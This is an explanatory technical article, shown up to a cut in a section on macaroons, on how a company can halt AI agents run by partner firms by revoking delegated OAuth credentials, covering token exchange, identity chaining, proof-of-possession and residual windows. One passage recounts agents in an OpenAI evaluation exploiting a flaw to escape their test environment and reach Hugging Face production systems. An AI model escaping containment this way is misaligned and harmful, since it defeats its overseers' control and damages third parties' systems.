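# Revoking Delegated Credentials to Stop AI Agents Run by Other Companies

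## What withdrawing an agent's authority does, and who is involved

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions in other software, such as searching a database, sending a message or placing an order. To prove to a service that it may make a request, the agent attaches a credential to it, usually a string of characters called a token. The token represents authority that a person or company has delegated to the agent, which means giving it part of their own authority while remaining identifiable as the source. The agent can in turn delegate part of that authority to another agent. The sequence from the person or company through one or more agents to the agent that finally acts is called a delegation chain.

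Revocation means declaring a credential or a delegation invalid before it expires. It is a routine administrative act, such as disconnecting an app from an email account, but it may also be a way to halt an AI agent. The overseer, the person entitled to decide that an agent must stop, often cannot access the machine where the agent runs because another company owns it. But the overseer's own company issued some of the agent's authority and can revoke it. How well this stops the agent depends on who holds which credential and on what the overseer means by "stop".

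### One purchase, three companies

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that connects agents to tools and data sources. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google released in April 2025, lets one agent hand a task to another, including an agent that a different company built and runs.

Suppose a purchasing manager at Company A authorises A's agent to buy parts. A's agent engages Company B's sourcing agent to find suppliers and prices, and B's agent engages Company C's ordering agent to place the orders. B's agent has to read A's parts list, and C's agent has to enter purchase orders in A's order system, where each order commits A's money. B's agent also uses B's subscriptions to price databases, and C's agent uses C's accounts with suppliers, none of which A issued. From A's side, the agents of B and C are downstream agents, because each received its task or authority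 from another agent. At 12:00 the manager finds that the parts list is wrong and wants everything stopped.

Arrangements like this exist. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes agents that already run transactions and chains of sub-agents across company boundaries, mostly without continuous human supervision. A press release from the Linux Foundation, which hosts the A2A protocol, says that more than 150 organisations support A2A and that supply chains are among its uses (*A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*, 2026). Supporting a standard means much less than running three-company chains on it, but companies already have the technology the example needs.

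A's staff can kill A's agent because it is a process on machines that A controls, but this may not affect the other two agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that a delegated agent can continue after its parent changes its plan. Ending B's process requires administrative access to B's machines, which A doesn't have.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains to developers that, under A2A's design, a caller gets a card describing the other agent, a task ID and the states the task passes through. The caller does not get the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. A's agent can ask to cancel the task, but B's software has to act on the request. A also can't see past B, so the manager may not know that Company C is involved.

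The manager can also phone B. This may be the fastest route, but it works only if somebody at B answers, agrees and knows which process to end. B then has to go through the same thing with C.

A controls access to its own systems without anyone's help. C's agent can keep running, but if A's order system refuses its requests, it cannot enter another purchase order there. This makes revocation an attractive way to stop an agent. Because the service blocks the requests, revocation works just as well on an agent that ignored a cancellation message or never received one.

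### The roles and tokens of OAuth

Most of the mechanisms for withdrawing an agent's authority come from OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving one application limited access to a person's data or accounts in another. Before OAuth, the application usually asked for the person's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains that this gave the application far more access than it needed, and that the person could cut it off only by changing the password, which cut off every other application too. OAuth gives each application its own credential, partly so that the person can withdraw one application's access without affecting the rest.

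Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed secrets that several programs use. An overseer who revokes a shared key to stop one agent also stops every other program that uses the key.

OAuth distinguishes four roles.

| Role | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| User (in the standard, "resource owner") | Grants access | The purchasing manager, on behalf of Company A |
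| Client | Makes requests with a token | A's agent, and the agents of B and C whenever they call A's systems |
| Authorization server | Issues, renews and revokes tokens | A's login service |
| Resource server | Holds the data or performs the action, and accepts or refuses a token | A's order system and A's parts list |

The client usually starts by sending the user's browser to the authorization server, where the user logs in and approves the request, so the client never receives the password. The authorization server then issues the client a token. The client attaches the token to each request, and the resource server checks it before responding. Agents act as clients in this scheme, though one agent can hold two roles at once. For example, B's agent is a client when it reads A's parts list and a server when A's agent sends it a task.

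The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses the same roles. Its *Authorization* (2026) treats a protected MCP server as a resource server, which must answer an invalid or expired token with an HTTP 401 error. A revocation reaches the agent through this error. However, the same document makes authorization optional, so some tool servers may not require a token that could be revoked.

OAuth has two main kinds of token, access tokens and refresh tokens. The client presents an access token to the resource server. This token has a limited lifetime and carries one or more scopes, which are labels for what its holder may do, such as "orders:create". A refresh token usually lasts longer and goes only to the authorization server, which exchanges it for a new access token with the same or narrower scope. Stopping an agent requires dealing with both, because if A revokes only the access token, the client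 can use its refresh token to get another. Revoking only the refresh token may leave the current access token working until it expires.

Access tokens also differ in how a resource server checks them. Some are reference numbers that the resource server has to look up. Others are self-contained, meaning the authorization server puts the permissions in the token and signs it, so the resource server can verify the signature without contacting another system. A self-contained token is quick to check, but if A's login service revokes it at 12:00, A's order system will keep accepting it, because the order system doesn't check with the login service.

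A's login service and the systems that accept its tokens form a trust domain, the set of systems that accept credentials from the same issuer. OAuth works well within a single trust domain. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, finds existing methods effective for a single agent that uses many tools within one trust domain, but finds significant gaps as soon as agents cross into another domain or delegate to agents there. Otsuka and colleagues similarly find that OAuth 2.0 handles one hop of delegation well but lacks a way to chain several. In the example, OAuth covers the manager's grant to A's agent but not the later hops to the agents of B and C.

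Some of the difficulty is administrative. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an identity project that began at Cisco, describes how a company sets up calls to a partner's agent under the conventional model. Someone has to register a client at the partner's authorization server, exchange a secret, and maintain both the registration and the secret. They have to do this for each partner and each agent.

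Each hop in the chain tends to have its own token, whether B's agent obtains it by token exchange (trading one token for another) or from a different issuer. MCP servers, for instance, must accept only tokens issued specifically for them and must not pass on any others. A can directly revoke only the tokens its own authorization server issued. If B's authorization server gave C's agent a token for B's systems, only B can revoke it.

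### Which documents are standards

Engineers are writing specifications to close these gaps. Many of these are drafts, which vary a good deal in standing. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, developed OAuth. The IETF publishes its finished documents as numbered RFCs, originally "requests for comments". The OAuth 2.0 framework, RFC 6749, went through public review and approval by the IETF's steering group.

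An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone can write and submit. The IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page warns that drafts have no formal status and may change or disappear at any time. An individual draft is therefore only a proposal from its authors.

A draft gains some standing when a working group adopts it. Farrel and Crocker (2014), in *Handling of Internet-Drafts by IETF Working Groups*, explain that the group then controls the text, and substantive changes need its rough consensus. The file name of a working-group draft begins with "draft-ietf-", while an individual draft usually has an author's surname in place of "ietf". An adopted draft may not become an RFC, and some RFCs, including Farrel and Crocker's, are informational rather than standards.

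A draft's status can change within months. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues described AIMS, a proposal for agent identity, as an individual submission whose security sections were not yet written. By September, the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted the individual draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) and replaced it with a working-group draft under the AIMS name.

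A specification's formal status also doesn't determine whether companies use it. MCP requires authorization servers to implement OAuth 2.1, which is still a working-group draft, and MCP and A2A are specifications from their own projects, outside the IETF. A stop that has to work at three companies depends on all three having implemented the same specification, and an individual draft gives B and C little reason to have done so.

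### What "stop" can mean

When the manager asks for everything to stop, this could mean that the programs at B and C should stop running. It could mean that they should lose their authority, so that services refuse their credentials even though the programs still run. Or it could mean that there should be no further effects, so that nobody orders another part, commits A's money or passes A's data to anyone else. The manager almost certainly cares most about effects, but revocation acts directly only on authority.

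Any of these can happen without the others. C's agent might enter an order at 11:58 and crash at 11:59, so the process has ended but the parts still ship. Or A's order system might refuse C's agent from 12:01, but the agent might keep running and use C's own supplier accounts to finish the job. But if every remaining step needed A's order system, revocation alone would prevent further orders, even though two programs were still running.

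Zhou and Zhang explain that how much revocation prevents depends on how far an operation has progressed. Revoking access to a data source blocks future reads, but a copy that the agent has already stored needs separate controls. Revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted; cancelling it requires the cooperation of the service executing it. Information that has reached a recipient cannot be recalled. By revoking access at 12:00, A can therefore prevent B's agent from reading the parts list again, but this does not affect the copy the agent made at 10:30. The order from 11:58 is in-flight work, accepted before the revocation took effect, so somebody has to find it and cancel it separately.

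Revocation also works only if the agent depends on authority somebody gave it. AGNTCY recounts an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents, told to solve a security benchmark, exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape their test environment and then reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AGNTCY concludes that companies should tie authority to a task rather than to an agent. An overseer could not have closed the access those agents gained through the flaw by revoking their tokens, because no authorization server had issued it. C's supplier accounts are legitimate and involve no misbehaviour, but A cannot revoke them either.

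### A test for a dependable stop

Anyone who relies on revocation to stop other companies' agents needs the stop to reach every downstream agent within a known time and to leave evidence that it did.

Reach currently appears to be the hardest of these. South calls revocation in delegation chains a largely unsolved problem. When agents have passed on restricted tokens without contacting the issuer, there is no clear, immediate way to revoke the other agents' access when the first agent loses its own. A2A does not provide one. Its current working draft includes a state in which an agent pauses to request authorization but, according to AGNTCY, does not define how long the resulting permission lasts or how to revoke it. Those rules have to come from the agent's implementation, the credential's issuer or an extension to the protocol, so B and C may have different rules or none.

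The residual window is the interval after a revocation in which some party still accepts the withdrawn authority. Its length matters because agents keep working during it. If C's agent enters one order a minute and the window is fifteen minutes, the manager should expect up to fifteen more orders after noon, and an overseer can plan around that number. The slow cases do the damage, so an overseer can't plan the same way around a revocation that usually takes two seconds but has no upper limit.

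Evidence that a revocation has taken effect has to come from the place where the agent acts. A confirmation from A's authorization server shows only that the server recorded the revocation, not that the order system has begun to refuse the token. Zhou and Zhang describe a harder case, in which a request timed out before the revocation. Withdrawing the grant blocks a second attempt but does not establish whether the first one succeeded, and the only way to find out is to ask the service or obtain its record. An overseer legally required to be able to halt the system will also want such records. In the example, the useful record is an entry in the order system's log showing that it refused C's agent at a particular minute. The lack of new orders since 12:05 is much weaker evidence, because C's agent may have had nothing to order.

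## Issuing authority to an agent so that it can be withdrawn later

How precisely Company A can cut off an agent at noon depends on what its login service did when it issued the agent's token. If the token doesn't name the agent, A may be unable to stop the agent without also locking out the purchasing manager. If the login service didn't record which tokens it derived from others, A may revoke one token while those derived from it keep working. Both problems can arise even when every token comes from A's own login service.

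### A token exchange, step by step

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) defines the standard procedure for trading one token for another. It is an approved IETF standard, and many newer proposals for agents build on it. Suppose the manager has logged in to a purchasing application at A, and A's agent now needs a token that A's order system will accept. The exchange goes as follows.

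1. The agent sends a request to A's login service and normally proves its own identity with a secret or a key. Each company decides whether to require this proof. Without it, anyone who has stolen a token can trade it for others.
2. The request contains a subject_token, which represents the person for whom the agent is asking, here the manager. It can also contain an actor_token, which represents the party that will act, here A's agent.
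3. The request can name the service where the agent will use the new token (the "audience") and the scope it wants. The agent is asking for every listed scope at every listed service, so two scopes at two services make four permissions.
4. The login service validates the tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this manager. The manager's token can include a "may_act" claim to help with that decision. A claim is a named statement inside a token, and this one names a party that may act for the token's subject.
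5. The login service issues the new token, usually with its lifetime in seconds. It must also state the scope if it granted something other than what the agent requested.

Decoded, the new token for A's agent might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-a-login",
  "sub": "purchasing-manager",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-a" },
  "aud": "company-a-orders",
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "iat": 1796644500,
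  "exp": 1796645400,
  "jti": "token-7f3a"
}
```

The "iss" claim identifies the issuer, "sub" identifies the subject, whose authority is being used, and "act" identifies the actor, the agent using it. "aud" is the audience, and "jti" is a unique identifier for this token. The two long numbers are the times of issue and expiry in seconds since 1970, equivalent to 11:55 and 12:10 on 7 December 2026.

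If B's agent later obtains a token derived from this one, the login service can name B's agent in the "act" claim and nest A's agent inside it as an earlier actor. This chain is informational only. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that RFC 8693 sets no interoperable rules for preserving or validating it, so the chain can misstate who delegated to whom.

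### Naming the agent or hiding it behind the user

The token above expresses delegation, in which A's agent keeps its own identity and the token identifies it to the order system as acting for the manager. Jones and colleagues contrast this with impersonation, in which the agent gets a token that identifies only the manager. Within the rights that token grants, the order system cannot distinguish the agent from the manager. The decoded token would look the same as the one above but without the "act" line.

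A company can end up with impersonation without choosing it. The actor_token is optional, and Jones and colleagues note in one of their examples that a request without one cannot produce delegation. Even when a request includes both tokens, the login service determines whether the result names both parties.

With delegation, A can revoke tokens by actor, by subject, or by both. Withdrawing the tokens that name A's agent as the actor stops that agent for every user without affecting the manager's own access. Withdrawing the tokens that name the manager as the subject stops every agent acting for the manager, including any the manager has forgotten about. Withdrawing only the tokens that name both stops the agent from acting for the manager but lets it keep working for the manager's colleagues.

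With impersonation, the order system can identify the agent's requests only by the manager's name. Blocking that name stops the agent but also locks out the manager, who may need the system at that moment to cancel the bad orders. A's login service may still be able to identify the agent's token if it recorded which client requested it. RFC 8693 defines a "client_id" claim for this purpose, though several agents can share one client. The order system's log is likely to be less useful because it attributes the agent's orders to the manager, so it also can't confirm that a stop has worked.

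Impersonation suits an older system that supports only human users, because the system can accept the token unchanged. But impersonation is a poor choice for an agent that someone may need to stop.

### What happens to the new token when A revokes the old one

By default, revoking the token the agent traded in has no effect on the token it got back. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as "a one-time event" that creates no tight link between the two. The new token's expiry may depend on the original's, but renewing the original later does not change the new token. They accept that it may be desirable for revoking one token to revoke the other, but they leave this to the implementation, token type or deployment.

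The original token also normally stays valid after an exchange, so the agent can trade it again. Suppose A's agent starts the day with a token that lasts until 18:00 and trades it at 11:55 for the fifteen-minute order token shown above. At noon, A's login service revokes the all-day token. The agent can't use it for another exchange, but the order token is a separate credential and may work until 12:10. If A revoked only the order token, the agent could trade the all-day token for a new one. A has to revoke both, and should start with the all-day token so that the agent can't make another exchange in between.

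A refresh token can make the gap much longer. According to Jones and colleagues, exchanging one temporary credential for another typically does not produce a refresh token, but the login service can issue one if the client needs access after the original credential has stopped being valid, for instance when the user is no longer logged in. This is sensible for an agent that works overnight, but it means the agent may be able to renew its access long after A has revoked the credential it started with. The gap therefore has no fixed upper limit unless the refresh token itself expires.

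The number of tokens can grow quickly too. If A's agent obtains tokens for ten helper agents, and each of those obtains tokens for ten more, A may revoke the first token and still have 110 others to deal with.

RFC 8693 does not guarantee a cascade, in which revoking a delegation also revokes the authority derived from it. The standard covers tokens in many formats, including tokens from other issuers, and a login service that accepts another company's token may receive no notice when that company revokes it. To guarantee a cascade, the standard would have had to define how to send that notice. A buyer therefore can't assume that a product has a cascade because its feature list includes "supports RFC 8693". The buyer can test for one by exchanging a token for a second one, revoking the first and checking whether the order system refuses the second.

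*OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) closes part of the gap by narrowing the options in existing OAuth standards and adding some firm rules for token exchange. A delegated token must not outlast the token it came from or have a broader scope, and it must still name the original person as the subject. However, Kumar only recommends that a company be able to revoke everything derived from one original authorization, and leaves the method to implementers. The expiry rule limits the window, but the window may still be long, since a token derived from the all-day token could work until 18:00. The profile is only an individual draft, and Kumar describes its reference implementation, Grantex, as incomplete.

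### On-behalf-of flows

Companies needed a way for one service to call another for a logged-in user long before they had AI agents. They usually use an on-behalf-of flow. The user logs in to an application, which passes the user's token to a service behind it. That service trades the token at the company's authorization server for one that the next service accepts. In an example from Jones and colleagues, the new token lasts one minute. The user sees only the first login, and nobody asks for approval of the services further back. This is reasonable when one company runs all the services and they do the same thing every time.

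It fits agents less well, because a user may want to approve one agent and not another. Senarath (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, argued that token exchange has no built-in way to obtain a user's explicit consent for a particular agent. This was the first version of a draft on on-behalf-of authorization for AI agents. The last version, by Thilina and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, renamed the main parameters requested_actor and actor_token. (Thilina and Senarath are the same person.)

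The procedure starts when the purchasing application sends the manager's browser to A's login service, with a requested_actor parameter that names the agent. The login service authenticates the manager and shows which application and agent are asking for which scopes. If the manager agrees, the login service returns a short-lived code tied to the manager, the application and the agent. The application then submits the code with an actor_token, the agent's own credential. Before issuing an access token, the login service checks that this credential belongs to the agent the manager approved. In the last version, a refusal by a resource server can start the whole procedure, so the manager has to decide only when the agent attempts the access.

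The resulting token names the user, the application and the agent, so an overseer can withdraw it in several ways. Senarath lists five possible triggers for revocation. The effects in the table follow from what the token names, assuming A's systems act on each trigger.

| What A withdraws | What should stop | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's consent for the agent | This agent's work for the manager | The agent's work for other people |
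| The agent's own credential | All of the agent's delegated access | The agent, if somebody issues it a new credential |
| The agent's identity | The agent, for every user | Other agents in the same application |
| The application | Every agent that works through it | The same agents in other applications |
| The manager's account | Every agent acting for the manager, and the manager's own access | Agents acting for other people |

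Senarath requires resource servers or authorization servers to have a way to check whether a token is still valid. But in the draft's sequence of steps, the example for the resource server is an offline check of the token's signature and claims. A company that copied this example would have a token that correctly names every party but still works after A has revoked it.

Thilina and Dissanayaka last revised the draft in August 2025, and it expired in February 2026. A can still build the flow for its own systems, but can't count on B or C having implemented it. The OpenID Foundation's proposals for on-behalf-of flows face a different objection. They rely on sending a person a separate request for approval, which Otsuka and colleagues argue cannot keep up with the rate at which autonomous agents work.

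### What the OAuth working group has taken up

A few months after the draft expired, the OAuth working group formally took on the problem in its new charter, the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), which the IETF approved on 4 June 2026. The charter includes mechanisms for authorizing automated agents that work for users, even when they act across several organisations' systems. None of its three milestones is specific to agents, though. They cover a format for digital credentials, OAuth 2.1, and transaction tokens, which carry the context of a request between one company's internal services.

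One obstacle is the number of proposals. At a meeting three days before the approval, George Fletcher, who had been tracking the proposals, counted 32 agent drafts in six months, seven of which dealt with the mechanics of delegation (IETF, *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03*, 2026). He also argued that naming a subject and an actor, as RFC 8693 does, is not enough to represent agents. Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, one of the group's chairs, replied that existing work had priority and that new drafts would need discussion and people willing to implement them. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, makes a complaint related to Fletcher's, that existing specifications don't describe the actor consistently across token types.

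The mid-June document list of the IETF's OAuth working group, *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)*, shows no adopted draft with agents in its title, but many individual ones. The programme for the group's July meeting included a presentation on agent use cases and gaps. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is intended as a foundation for future extensions, so it precedes the design of any mechanism. In November, people were still announcing new individual agent drafts on the IETF's OAuth mailing list.

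Some of the work may also move elsewhere. Dick Hardt, the editor of the original OAuth 2.0 standard, told the June meeting that OAuth lacks the right foundation for what agents need. He has written a separate protocol called AAuth, which had three deployments at the time. In November, he posted to the OAuth list about an AAuth working group at the OpenID Foundation.

Anyone who now has to build a way to stop an agent will therefore mostly use general OAuth standards. Kasselman and colleagues, who include engineers at OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, take the same approach in their best practices for agents and define no new protocol. Besides token exchange, two existing standards are particularly useful. One describes permissions in more detail than a scope can, and the other ties a token to its holder.

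### Setting a purchase limit

The scope "orders:create" permits its holder to create orders, but it does not specify how many, from whom or at what price. A could define a scope such as "orders:create:max5000", but it would need another label for every limit. It would also be unclear whether 5000 means euros or dollars, and whether it applies to each order or to all of them together.

RFC 9396, published in 2023 as *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, allows a client to ask for a structured description of what it may do. This description goes in a field called "authorization_details", and each kind of permission can have its own fields. For the parts purchase it might be:

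```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "purchase_order",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "task": "parts-dec-07",
  "max_total": { "amount": "5000.00", "currency": "EUR" }
}]
```

Kumar recommends this form for financial limits, with an explicit currency, over a bare number in the token.

A spending limit reduces the damage that an agent can do during the residual window. If C's agent enters one order a minute for fifteen minutes, a limit of €5,000 per order allows it to spend €75,000. A limit of €5,000 in total caps the loss at €5,000, however long the window lasts. The token cannot keep a running total, so A's order system has to add up the orders from all agents holding tokens for the same task and refuse any order that would exceed the limit. Kumar's profile leaves such budgets outside its core requirements, so A would have to build this part itself.

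The same kind of description can cover a single purchase. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes an early draft that lets a resource server demand human approval for a particular operation. A's order system would reject the agent's request and return a signed description of the order. The agent would pass this to its client application, which would present it to A's login service. The login service would find the right person to approve the order, perhaps the manager or somebody in compliance. After the approval, it would issue a token for exactly that order, and the agent would try again. Because the order system signs the description, the agent could not get approval for one order and then place a different one.

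Tokens like these leave much less to revoke. If the manager stops approving orders at noon, the agent can place only those that somebody has already approved. But an agent that enters one order a minute would need sixty approvals an hour, and the person giving them would probably stop reading the requests. A company would do better to require approval only for orders above some amount and to limit the combined total of the smaller ones.

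### Tying a token to its holder

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, so the order system accepts it from whoever presents it. A's agent could pass its token to B's agent, or leave it in a log where another program finds it, and the order system would still record A's agent as the actor. Kumar considers bearer tokens especially hazardous for agents because agents may pass data through tools, logs, prompts and subprocesses.

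RFC 9449 defines Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to a cryptographic key so that somebody who copies the token can't use it without the key. The agent generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. When it requests a token, it signs a short proof with the private key, and the login service puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. The agent then signs a new proof for every request it makes with the token, and the order system checks each proof against the fingerprint.

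Kumar's profile requires either DPoP or a similar method based on certificates. It also prohibits a login service from tying a token to an uploaded public key until the agent proves that it holds the matching private key. Without that proof, an attacker could register someone else's key.

DPoP helps with revocation mainly because it makes agents obtain their own tokens. B's agent cannot use a token handed over by A's agent without the matching private key, so it has to request its own, which A's login service can revoke separately. This fails if A's agent shares its private key along with the token, or if it signs and forwards requests from B's agent. DPoP also does not affect whether a revocation reaches the order system.

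### What to record when issuing a token

A's login service has to find the right tokens before it can revoke them. RFC 8693 doesn't require the service to keep the records it needs for this, so A has to decide which records to keep before the first agent starts work.

A should begin with a separate grant for each task. A grant is the login service's record that somebody approved some access. If the manager approved A's agent once, for purchasing in general, withdrawing that approval to stop the faulty parts order would also stop an unrelated order for office chairs, and an overseer who knows this may hesitate. To avoid a separate click for every task, the manager can approve a broad range of purchases, and the login service can issue narrower grants within it. This is compatible with Kumar's rules, under which an automated policy may narrow what a person has approved but may not replace the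 approval.

Each grant and token also needs an identifier for the running copy of the agent. Otsuka and colleagues point out that one agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances. If the records call all of these "agent-a", A can only stop all of them or none. Participants at the OAuth group's June meeting discussed the same distinction between an identifier for an instance and one for its class. A should keep both, because the fault may be in one copy or in the configuration they all share.

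The third item is a parent identifier, which shows the token from which the login service derived the new one. RFC 8693 has no claim for this, and Kumar treats it as a detail of each company's database. With all of these in place, the records for the parts purchase might look like this, assuming that A's login service issued every token:

| Token | Agent | Task | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | A's agent, copy 3 | Parts | None |
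| T2 | B's agent, copy 1 | Parts | T1 |
| T3 | C's agent, copy 8 | Parts | T2 |
| T4 | A's agent, copy 3 | Office chairs | None |

When the manager stops the parts purchase, the login service revokes T1, T2 and T3, and the order for chairs continues. If only B's agent has gone wrong, the parent column shows that the login service must revoke T3 as well as T2. The column is needed because the order system can't refuse C's agent on the grounds that B's agent appears earlier in T3's nested actors. RFC 8693 requires the order system to disregard earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request.

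The table should also include any refresh tokens, and it should identify each token by its "jti" value rather than contain the token itself. Kumar prohibits servers from logging access tokens and refresh tokens, because anyone who could read the log could copy them. The login service has to write each row when it issues the token, because T2 may not contain anything that identifies T1. If C's agent got its token from B's authorization server, A's table has no row for it.

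## Passing authority to agents at other companies

The authorization server that issues a token usually belongs to the company whose systems the token gives access to. A's login service therefore issues the tokens for A's parts list and order system, and A can revoke them directly even when agents at B and C hold them. But B issues the token that A's agent uses to call B's sourcing agent, and C issues the token that B's agent uses to call C's ordering agent. A can't revoke those itself, so it has to stop new ones from being issued and wait for the old ones to expire, or get B and C to revoke them.

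### Exchanging a token at home for an assertion

Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe a general method known as identity chaining. It combines token exchange with an older OAuth standard, under which an authorization server accepts an assertion (a signed statement from an issuer it trusts) and returns an access token. If A's agent needs to call B's sourcing agent, the steps are:

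1. A's agent finds the address of B's authorization server, either from information that B publishes or from a fixed list.
2. The agent asks A's login service to exchange a token it already holds, and names B's authorization server as the destination.
3. A's login service checks its policy and returns an assertion addressed to B's authorization server.
4. The agent presents the assertion to B's authorization server.
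5. B's authorization server verifies the signature with A's public key, finds the subject in its own records and issues an access token.
6. The agent uses this access token to call B's sourcing agent.

The fifth step requires B to have already decided to trust A's key. When B's agent engages C's agent, B and C go through the same steps.

Identity chaining is close to becoming a standard. The IETF's steering group has approved it, and in late August 2026 version 17 was waiting for final editing before publication as an RFC.

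If A revokes its agent's token at 12:00, A's login service will stop issuing assertions for that agent. But B's authorization server checks only an assertion's signature and expiry time, so it can still accept one issued just before 12:00. In the draft's examples, the assertion and the access token each last 60 seconds. B's server could therefore exchange that assertion for an access token just before 12:01, and the token would work until almost 12:02. The longest the agent can keep its access after revocation is the lifetime of the assertion plus the lifetime of the access token.

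A refresh token from B would break this limit. Schwenkschuster and colleagues advise B's authorization server not to issue one, partly because the agent could use it to keep getting access tokens at B after A revoked its access. Without a refresh token, the agent has to go back to A's login service once its assertion expires, and A can refuse. The advice is a "should not", so B can ignore it and still comply. A can check B's responses for a refresh token, which would arrive with the access token.

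Access can last longer after a revocation when the chain includes more companies. Just before 12:02, B's agent could exchange the token it received from A's agent for an assertion that B's authorization server issues and addresses to C's authorization server. With the same lifetimes, the resulting token could work at C until almost 12:04. B's server has no basis for refusing the exchange because it hasn't been notified of A's revocation. Each further company adds another two minutes, unless every authorization server follows a rule like the one in Kumar's profile, that a new token must not expire later than the token it came from.

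An assertion can name several authorization servers as its audience, but Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend naming only one. If A's assertion named both B's and C's servers, B's server could present it to C's. A would then have authorised access at C without A's login service receiving a separate request that named C.

To enter orders at A, C's agent needs a token from A, where the authority originated. C's authorization server gives the agent an assertion addressed to A's login service, which then issues the token for the order system. A can revoke this token at noon and refuse further assertions from C. If necessary, A can stop trusting C's public key, which prevents every agent at C from getting new tokens this way.

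A may have trouble working out which token to revoke, though. Each authorization server along the way can add, change or remove claims, and identity chaining doesn't define a format for the result. Servers can have legitimate reasons for these changes, such as the manager having a different username at B or A not wanting B to see internal account details. But when the request returns to A, it may no longer include the information that identified the parts purchase. A's records would then contain a token for C's agent with nothing in the parent column, and A might have to revoke all of C's tokens to be sure of stopping the purchase.

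### Relying on a shared identity provider

Many companies let their staff log in to outside applications through a single identity provider. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) extends this arrangement to connections between applications, an approach informally called Cross App Access. The working-group draft is a more specific version of identity chaining, and its use cases include AI agents that use external tools.

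In an ordinary OAuth connection, the user approves one application's access to another without involving the identity provider, so an administrator who disables the manager's login may not know the connection exists. With Cross App Access, the application has to go through the provider. The manager logs in to A's purchasing application, which sends the provider proof of the login and receives an assertion addressed to B's authorization server. B already trusts the provider to identify A's staff, so it can issue an access token without asking the manager for approval.

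B still issues the final token and decides what it permits, so B has to revoke it. A's administrators can only make the provider refuse new assertions. The wait is again the sum of two lifetimes, but in the draft's examples the assertion lasts five minutes and the access token lasts 24 hours. If B used those values, a stop at noon might not take full effect until 12:05 the next day. The values are only illustrations, but a short-lived assertion doesn't guarantee a short-lived token, so A needs to agree the token's lifetime with B.

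Parecki and colleagues also advise B against issuing a refresh token. But the agent may have one from the identity provider and can use it to get new assertions without the manager logging in again. In one of the draft's examples, such a token lasts 14 days. A has to revoke it along with the agent's other credentials, and can do so because the provider that issued it works for A.

Cross App Access can work better than plain identity chaining over several hops. An assertion issued for B's authorization server must not be used at C's, so B's service has to get a new one from an identity provider that C trusts, or use some other mechanism. If C trusts A's provider, A can see that C is involved and can refuse any new access at C from noon onwards. *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a procedure for such onward requests that carries evidence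 of the delegation chain without making the user log in again. But C probably has no reason to trust A's provider if B chose C and A has never dealt with C.

A is also limited in how precisely it can target a stop. A request for an assertion can include a token for the agent, but Parecki and colleagues leave future extensions to define how the provider should process that token. One provider might therefore name the agent in the assertion while another names only the manager and the application.

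For urgent cases, *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request that an outside identity provider could send to an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens. A's provider could use it to revoke the manager's 24-hour tokens at B before they expire, but this would also disconnect the manager's other applications from B. The proposal is only an individual draft, so B may not support it.

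### Agents that act in their own company's name

C's ordering agent might use A's order system on behalf of C, not A's purchasing manager. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) sketches how a platform that hosts agents could vouch for such agents. Carleton works at Anthropic but describes the draft as exploratory and not the company's position.

A's administrator approves C's issuer on the platform once. From then on, the platform signs an assertion for each agent, and A's login service exchanges it for an access token. The login service must accept agents it has no record of, so that C can create new ones without asking A. The login service must not issue refresh tokens.

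To retire an agent, the platform stops signing assertions for it. Carleton calculates how long the agent keeps access by adding the time left on any assertion to the lifetime of any access token already issued. The platform cannot yet signal to A's login service that an agent is permanently retired.

A can also block the agent itself. The platform never reuses an agent's identifier, so blocking it can't affect a different agent. But C could create a replacement with a new identifier and the same role, and A's login service would accept it. To prevent this, A has to withdraw the permissions it gives to that role or remove C's issuer from its approved list. Removing the issuer blocks new tokens for every agent that C runs on the platform.

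### Tokens that the holder can narrow

All of these methods involve an authorization server at every hop. With some other tokens, the holder can add restrictions and pass the result on without contacting anyone. The best-known example is the macaroon, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014.

A macaroon uses a function called HMAC, which turns a secret key and a piece of text into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. Each code then serves as the key for the next:

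```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "parts-dec-07")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "may only create orders")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "total at most EUR 2000")
```

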